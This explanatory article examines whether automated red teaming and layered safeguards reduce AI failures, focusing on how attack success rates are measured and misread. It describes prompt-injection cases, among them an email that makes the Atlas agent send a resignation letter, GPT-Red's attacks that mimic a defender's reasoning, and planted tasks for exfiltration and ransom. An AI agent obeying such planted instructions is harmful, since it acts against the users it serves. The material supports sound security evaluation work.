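# Do automated red teaming and hybrid architectures reduce severe failures and hallucinations in deployed AI systems?

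## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs that browse the web, send email or edit files on a person's behalf. These systems sometimes fail in ways their developers did not foresee. Developers and security vendors offer two remedies. Automated red teaming uses software, usually another language model, to search for inputs that make an AI system fail. A hybrid architecture combines a language model with other components, such as filters or document retrieval. Each such component is a layer, whether it sits before, after or around the model.

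The claims for these remedies vary in strength. *Stop Guessing*, a sales page for automated red teaming from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, promises that engineers will know exactly where their guardrails are weak. Knowing this would not by itself reduce the number of failures. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, claims a reduction. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company built to attack its other models. The headline result is "6x fewer failures" on OpenAI's hardest test of one kind of attack, compared with its best production model from four months earlier. To judge this result, a reader needs to know what OpenAI compared with what, how it counted a failure, who did the counting, and how closely the test resembles the system people use.

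The claims also concern two different outcomes. A severe failure is one whose harm is large and hard to reverse, as when an agent sends a customer's savings to a thief. A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or is not supported by the source the model cites or was given. The two overlap somewhat. Microsoft, writing about its own red teaming, calls hallucinations "ungrounded content" and notes that their impact varies greatly by application. An invented release date for a film is a nuisance, but an invented drug dose could kill someone. Still, we can learn little about one outcome from evidence about the other. Document retrieval may reduce false statements in a legal search tool without stopping an email from hijacking an agent, and a model that resists every hijacking can still misstate dates.

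Both remedies predate the present products. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a language model to a searchable index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages. They built on two earlier systems, REALM and ORQA, and already used the word "hybrid" for models of this type. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, one from the retrieval system and one from a similar model without retrieval. They judged the retrieval system's question more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other model's in 7.1%. Automated red teaming in its present form goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). At the company DeepMind, they used one language model to write questions for a chatbot, then ran its replies through a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories),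 which flagged tens of thousands as offensive. The systems in both papers are now dated, but three Infosys employees, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), still describe the scheme of attacker, target and judge as standard in their review, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*.

### From finding a failure to having fewer of them

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early study at the developer Anthropic, defines red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Any reduction in failures comes from the second step, because probing alone leaves the system unchanged. After probing, the developer can retrain the model on the attacks that worked, add a filter, narrow what the system has permission to do, or decide not to release it.

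OpenAI's work on Atlas, its web browser, is an example of the chain in a deployed product. Atlas has an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. The agent's main weakness is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to write such instructions by rewarding it when an attack worked. The attacking model sends a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of what the browser agent would do on reading it, including the agent's reasoning. The attacking model then revises the draft, and can repeat this process several times before settling on a final attack.

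One attack this process produced was an email, planted in the user's inbox, that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email during the task, follows its instructions, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against this class of attack, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. The same post describes two other measures that work through permissions. The agent is supposed to ask the user before consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of sites the task does not require. Both measures limit what a fooled agent can do, but neither makes the model better at spotting a malicious email.

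OpenAI found a failure and shipped a fix, but its post does not give the rate of successful attacks before and after the update. OpenAI writes that the cycle can materially reduce real-world risk, and in the same passage that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved". Measuring the reduction would require knowing whether the resignation email still works on the retrained agent, whether new emails of the same kind work, and how often real users encounter such attacks. Perez and colleagues traced an offensive joke to 546 copies in the chatbot's training text. They proposed removing such material and blocking certain phrases, but they did not apply these fixes and test the chatbot again.

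*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that red teaming is "merely a performative" exercise unless an organisation tracks its findings, fixes them and verifies that the fixes cause no new problems. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions for any red-teaming project, including who is responsible for the mitigation and how to evaluate whether it worked. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards), OpenAI commits to reproducing, mitigating and retesting the attacks that people report. The card also reports that the automated search used over 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, but this figure measures effort, not whether the search changed anything.

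A search that finds no flaws is also weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams frequently miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds. Findings also go out of date because developers keep changing a product after release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) acknowledges that an earlier exercise may no longer describe the updated system.

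### The kinds of layer

Input filters block requests that look dangerous or manipulative before they reach the model. Output filters do the same with the model's replies before the user sees them. Ganguli and colleagues tested an early output filter in which the model wrote sixteen replies, a second model scored each for harmlessness, and the user saw only the two that scored best.

Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents and having the model answer from them. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the model as receiving relevant outside knowledge along with the question, whereas an ordinary model receives only the question. The model can still give answers that are not in the documents. On one set of test questions, when none of the fetched passages contained the right answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still gave it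 11.8% of the time, presumably from what it had learned in training. A model can also produce wrong statements in this way.

An answer checker compares a finished answer with source documents or a set of rules, then passes, corrects or withholds it. A permission system restricts an agent's actions and does not change its text. For instance, it can limit which files the agent may open and whom it may write to, and require a person's consent for certain steps.

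Developers argue for stacking safeguards because severe harm takes several successful steps. In the card for the preview release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it has put barriers all along that chain, so that an attacker who completes one step still meets a safeguard further on. How much protection the safeguards add together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If two filters each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if the wording that fools one filter also fools the other, one in ten still gets through, and a competent attacker will look for that wording. Multiplying the published miss rates of separate layers is therefore unsafe, and testers have to attack the whole stack to measure its combined miss rate.

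### Attackers and ordinary users

Attacks and ordinary use need different measures, because an attacker looks for the worst case and tries again after each failure, while ordinary users experience the average error over mostly ordinary questions. An experiment by Perez and colleagues shows how much the results can differ for the same chatbot. When the attacking model wrote half a million questions of the sort one might ask a new acquaintance, the chatbot gave an offensive reply to 3.7% of them. When the researchers trained the attacking model to provoke offensive replies, the share rose above 40%. The trained model's questions repeatedly exploited one weakness, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

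Each percentage measures how often the chatbot failed on a particular set of questions, not its failure rate in general. Even the milder questions were machine-generated, so they may not match what customers would type. Perez and colleagues write that "Adversaries only need one attack to succeed", which puts defenders at a disadvantage because they have to withstand every attack.

A safeguard can seem effective on a fixed list of test questions but fail against people actively trying to defeat it. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 paid crowdworkers try to make several models misbehave. One model had a simple safeguard: its input began with sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. This safeguard had seemed effective on fixed tests in earlier work, but the model with it was not significantly harder for the crowdworkers to attack than the model without it.

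This is why researchers distinguish adaptive attacks, which are developed against the particular defence under test, from attacks taken from an existing list. They also classify attacks by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak does this for most requests in a domain, such as biology. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Results also differ by how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed more often when malicious instructions were hidden in content an agent processed than when they came through the chat window.

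### How failures are counted

The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, which has two common meanings. It can be the share of attempts that succeed, as Srivastava and colleagues define it, or the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches in any number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates generally reflect goals, even though the name suggests attempts. If an attacker has ten goals, makes twenty attempts at each and succeeds once on five of them, the attack success rate is 50% by goals and 2.5% by attempts. OpenAI uses both kinds of count in its post on GPT-Red. It compares the program with human red-teamers by the share of scenarios each could break, and it reports the robustness of its models as an average over attempts.

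The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In DeepMind's experiment it was a classifier. Ganguli and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to rate their own success from 0 to 4, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. A judge needs a criterion, but a precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts every reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure. Anyone could apply this rule perfectly, but it would measure nothing of interest. Both a judge's mistakes and the number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly change a published failure rate.

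Some red teaming is meant to show that a failure can happen, not to estimate its rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call such an example an "existence proof". The Atlas resignation email is one.

The hallucination rate measures factual errors as the share of a model's answers, or of the separate statements in them, that contain a hallucination. If a model gives a hundred answers of ten statements each, and twenty of the answers contain one false statement each, the rate is 20% of answers or 2% of statements. The rate also depends on how truth is tested. Lewis and colleagues called a statement factual if trusted external sources could corroborate it. A checker that only compares an answer with the documents the model received will pass a faithful summary of a mistaken article and flag a true statement that the article doesn't contain.

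A held-out test uses cases that the developer kept out of training, because a good score on training cases can mislead. If OpenAI had retrained its agent on the resignation email and then tested it on the same email, a pass would have shown only that the agent had learned that email. A test can also be only partly held out, as when its emails are new but all come from the attacking program that supplied the training examples.

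A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. False refusals matter because a system can lower any failure rate by doing less. A model that answers nothing, for example, produces no hallucinations and gives criminals no help. Among the models that Ganguli and colleagues tested, those that picked the most harmless of sixteen replies were the hardest to attack, but they tended to resist attacks by being evasive. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model can appear safer by refusing more. A reduction in failures is therefore hard to interpret without the false refusal rate.

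### Relative and absolute reductions

The absolute reduction is the fall in the failure rate, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is that fall divided by the starting rate. Press releases mostly give the relative figure, which doesn't show the starting rate. Both rows below could be reported as "50% fewer failures".

| Rate before | Rate after | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Failures per million uses |
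|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 50% | 2 percentage points | 40,000 before, 20,000 after |
| 0.004% | 0.002% | 50% | 0.002 percentage points | 40 before, 20 after |

The top row might describe wrong answers from a customer-service chatbot, and the bottom row an agent that deletes a user's files. The smaller absolute reduction can still matter more, because avoiding twenty catastrophes can outweigh avoiding twenty thousand wrong answers about opening hours. But it is much harder to establish, because measuring such rare failures requires very large samples. OpenAI's "6x fewer failures" is a relative reduction of about 83%, which could mean that the failure rate fell from 60% to 10% or from 0.06% to 0.01%.

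## Published attack success rates that changed when re-examined

Even when a publication gives both failure rates, they may count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 comparison of two jailbreak methods. Huang and colleagues had tested their own method, Generation Exploitation, and an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%, so they concluded that their method was more effective. But Generation Exploitation had hundreds of attempts at each request, while GCG had one.

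### One response against 392

GCG searches for text to add to a request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps per request, sent the final version to the model and generated one response. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next word. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and generated eight responses at each, or 392 per request. A scoring program selected the response it rated most harmful, and the judge, a similar program trained on different data, evaluated only that response.

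To write the two quantities as formulas, let J(R) be 1 if the judge counts response R as a success and 0 if it doesn't, and let P be the probability over harmful requests of the kind tested. The GCG figure estimates

P[ J(R) = 1 ]

The Generation Exploitation figure estimates, with one simplification,

P[ max( J(R₁), J(R₂), …, J(R₃₉₂) ) = 1 ]

The maximum equals 1 if any of the 392 responses succeeds. The simplification is that the judge evaluates all 392 responses instead of only the one the scoring program selects. Chouldechova and colleagues tried both methods and found that using the scoring program lowered the rate only modestly.

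A short calculation gives the value of the extra chances. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a request draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is 39.5% with 50 attempts and about 98% with 392. An attacker can therefore raise the share of goals achieved just by asking more often, even if no single response becomes more likely to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produced during its search and count a success if any of them worked. They don't predict which method would win, but they argue that the scores of 0.89 and 0.31 aren't enough to tell.

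They also repeated the experiment to see whether the settings mattered, drawing 49 responses per request at every setting. On the 13B model, the average chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 0.2 at almost all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed steadily as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

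It is unclear how much an elaborate jailbreak adds beyond repeating the original request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method roughly 50 attempts per request but the baseline, the request with no jailbreak, only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the attack success rate was 0.31 for the baseline, 0.88 for the best method and below 0.6 for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model unaltered and drew 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 0.83 of the requests.

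The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. The resampling also ran at a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had tried, and a product may never run at that setting. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) instead used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. With one response per request, none of their three judges had counted any successes. With 100 responses, the judges counted at least one success for 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests. One of the researchers also read the responses, without formal criteria, and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition alone therefore took this model from no observed failures to failures on about half the requests, even at an ordinary temperature.

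The number of attempts can also change which method scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on another small model, Vicuna. The first scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, and the second scored 32% with a single response. When they allowed each at most five responses, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The change also cut the first method's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain the whole reversal.

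### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities. They use the analogy of a medical trial, where comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one can't show that the new treatment is better, however large the trial. The comparison of 392 responses with one response has the same flaw, and a larger sample of requests would not fix it.

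The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it stands for. Two tests that allow the same number of attempts can still fail this condition if the requests are badly chosen or the judge makes mistakes.

Chu and colleagues meant each of their 160 requests to ask for something that the large AI companies prohibit, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as help build a system for political lobbying. A model that answers such questions gets a high failure rate without having done much wrong. A developer could lower that rate by training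 the model to refuse them, and the test would count these false refusals as an improvement in safety.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let a be the true rate, meaning the share of responses that really are successes for the attacker by the standard the testers meant to apply. Two numbers describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other responses that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a fraction a of the responses, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. The rest make up a fraction 1 − a, and the judge wrongly adds FPR × (1 − a). On average, then, the test will report

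expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, on which attacks succeed half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Their figures imply the error rates below.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate (a) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
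| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

Suppose B is last year's version of a product and A is this year's. The developer could report 23% fewer successful attacks on A even if A were no safer, because the judge might make different errors on A's style of answering. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't prevent this, and neither does knowing the judge's overall accuracy. Testers need the judge's error rates for each version separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report these.

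An earlier study by Andriushchenko and colleagues suggests that real judges behave like this. Both of its judges often misclassified one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A rule-based judge gave the study's jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the two judges ranked the models' safety in opposite orders.

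Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They applied eight judges from the research literature to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 7B and half from Llama 3 8B, all produced with GCG. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand under written criteria and counted 48 successes. The table gives the results for five of the judges. The percentages in brackets are each judge's true positive rate and false positive rate, calculated from the published counts.

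| Judge | Successes recognised, of 48 | Other responses wrongly counted, of 992 | Rate for Llama 2 | Rate for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 3.5% | 7.7% |
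| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are about equally vulnerable by the human labels. Llama 2 appears more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier, but less than half as vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation. Wan and colleagues traced both gaps to particular mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 involved requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which scores a reply without seeing the request, flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human had not counted as successful attacks. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, and were in effect flagged for saying what Llama 3 was refusing to do.

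Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The human labels come from one person, and someone else might have labeled some cases differently. Six of the eight judges rated the two models within one percentage point of each other, so most choices of judge would have led to the right conclusion here.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, one model wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. The search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal, while a person may well decide that it could not hurt anyone. Either standard is defensible, but the reader needs to know which one applies. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while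 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the program that judged the responses. The cutoff for success also affects the rate. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and counting a 3 or above as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top ratings gave 1.3%.

Judge error distorts the reported success rate most when real failures are rare, as they should be in a well-defended system. If a judge has the error rates of Llama Guard 3 in the table and 0.2% of attempts truly succeed, the formula gives a reported rate of about 2.2%, nearly all of it false alarms. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.1%, the reported rate falls only to about 2.1%, so the improvement would be almost invisible. Conversely, rewording the model's refusals could reduce false alarms and greatly lower the reported rate without changing safety.

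Repeated attempts make this worse, because every response is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues apply the repeated-attempts formula to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of unsuccessful responses as successes and its errors are independent, then after 50 attempts per goal it will credit the attacker with 39.5% of the goals, even if no attack ever worked. This helps explain the spread between 100% and 50% in their experiment with repeated requests. The judge that gave 100% only searched for refusal phrases, so it counted an attack as successful if just one response in a hundred lacked such a phrase, and some of the responses it accepted were incoherent. In another of their tests, a method that relied on translation scored 96.0% with that judge and 2.7% with a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The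 researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 had translated the request without answering it.

### New attacks on the same agent

A second re-examination used different attacks on the same system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, studied prompt injection against an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now two years old and several generations behind, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current agents resist attack. They are still useful evidence about testing, because earlier tests had ranked this model among the best at resisting prompt injection.

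CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests run in AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's planted task while working on an ordinary one for the user. This is less open to dispute than whether a text is harmful, because testers can check whether the agent took a specific action, for example sending an email. CAISI still had to fix various bugs in the scenarios before relying on them.

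The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of the user tasks in the office environment. On the user tasks they had set aside, the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of scenarios. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that a real attacker would not need detailed knowledge of the setting.

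The 11% attack success rate badly understated how often a motivated attacker could succeed against the same agent. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet did resist attacks better than the previous version, but CAISI observed that improvement on known attacks. Its post doesn't give the success rate of new attacks developed in the same way against the older version. A comparison on known attacks can't show whether the update made new attacks harder to find or only dealt with the old ones.

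CAISI also tested the effect of repeated attempts. Across five planted tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, the extra attempts alone raised the average to 80%.

The repeated-attempts formula applies to one task with a fixed chance of success, but 57% is an average over tasks whose chances differ widely. Using that average in the formula, with p = 0.57 and k = 25, would wrongly predict a success rate of practically 100%, since the chance that every attempt fails is 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the five tasks succeed on 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0% of single attempts, which averages 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four are all above 99.9% and the fifth is still at zero. The average rises only to 80%, because the easy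 tasks had little room to improve and the fifth never succeeds.

Two systems can have the same single-attempt attack success rate but very different rates after repeated attempts. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries each request 25 times will succeed at least once on about 93% of requests. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, the single-attempt rate is also 10%, but repeated attempts still succeed on only 10% of requests.

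Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this observation into a way of forecasting. They assume that the chances of success vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, fix its shape. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests on which the attacker still has no success is then roughly

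C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. Under the simple formula, doubling the attempts squares the probability of total failure, so it shrinks very fast. Under this one, doubling the attempts only multiplies it by 2^(−α), which is about 0.76 when α is 0.4. With the values they use in a simulation (α = 0.4 and β = 4), a single attempt succeeds about 9% of the time on average. The simple formula would then put success within 100 attempts at more than 99.9%, while the beta model gives about 74%.

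When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, their main method was off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a naive baseline. They also found a reversal like the one Nguyen and colleagues reported. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Their prediction model assumes that every request has some chance of success, so it always predicts that the attacker will eventually succeed. That assumption is wrong when the system makes an action impossible, for instance by not giving the agent permission to take it.

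The five tasks in the CAISI test also differed in how much harm they would do. One had the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another had it email the user's largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. This task succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously. A third planted task, downloading and running a malicious program, succeeded often and had severe consequences, since such a program can enable many other attacks. A lower average success rate would therefore offer little reassurance if only the harmless emails had become less successful.

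### Is an unlimited attacker a fair test?

The 11% and 81% results in the CAISI test support adaptive testing, and they are not an isolated case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive testing, the attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Fixed lists are a weak test because they consist of attacks that worked on earlier models. Defenders can prepare for those attacks, and a real attacker can try others.

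A developer might object that such tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computing power, but real attackers have limited time and money, and a company may notice thousands of suspicious requests and close the account. Most customers never attack the system at all. On this view, a 90% success rate in the laboratory greatly exaggerates the danger in use.

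Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence can be broken, and they say explicitly that they were not measuring how hard it is to break. The objection would be right if their 90% were a forecast of how often attacks succeed in use, but it is not. They follow a convention in computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has ample resources, so that the result reflects the defence and not the limitations of the tester. The convention still allows for defences that rely on attacks being impractical, such as modern encryption, which would take more computing to break than anyone can muster. But if a rented cluster of processors can defeat a defence in a day, a determined criminal can probably afford the attack.

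A buyer may also want to know how hard a defence is to break. One that takes a skilled team a week to break is worth more than one that takes ten minutes, but a test that records only whether a defence can be broken gives both the same result. Some developers therefore also report how many hours of expert effort an attack took. How often attacks succeed in use also depends on how many people try and what they want, which neither a fixed list of attacks nor an adaptive test measures.

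The results of adaptive testing depend on the attackers' skill, so a lower attack success rate for this year's product may mean only that this year's team was weaker or had less time. The comparison lacks conceptual coherence, one of the two conditions above, unless both versions face attackers of similar ability, with the same budget, who are free to adapt to each. A low rate is also weaker evidence than a high one, since red teams often miss flaws and persistent attackers tend to succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models.

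Publishing the number of attempts along with the success rate would remove some of the ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success rates at several numbers of attempts, along with the rates for an unmodified request given the same number of tries. If a developer published these rates for the old and new versions, readers could see whether the update stops attackers or only makes them try a few more times.

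## GPT-Red: training a model against an automated attacker

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and rewarding it for resisting. Researchers first used the method on small image classifiers. Developers now use it on language models, with attacks from human testers, real use or another language model. OpenAI says a common problem is that these collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model can learn to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A model can likewise pass a fixed set of tests and still be vulnerable to such an attacker.

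OpenAI built GPT-Red to replace the list with an attacker that keeps changing. It trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on a production model. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so the results are direct evidence about whether automated red teaming makes a released model more robust.

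GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. An indirect injection is planted in material an agent reads, like the resignation email in Atlas. In a direct injection, the user types a message meant to override the instructions of the company running the chatbot.

### How the attacker and defender train together

OpenAI builds attack exercises from tasks it already uses to train agents, such as searching the web, handling email or fixing code. One round of training has five steps.

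1. The training program picks a task, a defending model and one spot where an outsider could plausibly place text, such as the body of an email or a single search result. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, for instance to make the agent leak simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, along with feedback from judge models. It can then revise the draft, and it submits a final version when it is satisfied or out of time.
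3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The program puts the final attack in the chosen spot and lets the defender carry on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender did what the attack asked. The defender earns one if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task. The program then adjusts both models so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

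The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could win by doing nothing. Similarly, the validity checks stop GPT-Red from winning by altering something a real outsider could never reach, such as the search tool itself, which would teach the defender nothing useful. OpenAI limits GPT-Red to one tool response or a small set of unimportant files per attack. This limit is realistic for many attacks, but it excludes attackers who control several sources at once.

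Attacks are considerably stronger when the attacker can try drafts on the defender. In a separate OpenAI test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over many queries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

When the attacker and defender both learn, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rises and falls. It rises when the attacker finds a strategy that works and falls as the defender learns to resist it, and then the attacker tries another. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender mistook the attacker's plan for its own.

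In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In an early run with nine defenders, an attack that beat one did not always beat the other eight. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the attacker was adapting to each defender.

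After GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to generate attacks and added them to GPT-5.6's training. For one set of attacks, OpenAI measured how often each succeeded against a defending model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded less often and kept the rest for testing.

### The 2025 competition behind the main test

OpenAI's main test of indirect injection takes its scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition and designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI.

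Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and gave the participant one place to plant text. In one, the agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker tried to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack also failed if the agent's reply to the user revealed what it had done. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its reply.

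The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those its reply failed the judge's criteria. The models look much less secure when results are counted by scenario, because participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main analysis and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

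Successful attacks also accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model. The rate would have fallen if participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. Some of the successes came from reuse, since participants who found a good template could apply it again with small changes. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their rates are not real-world frequencies. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models. However, each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, but add that even a low rate matters when an agent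 processes thousands of outside messages a day.

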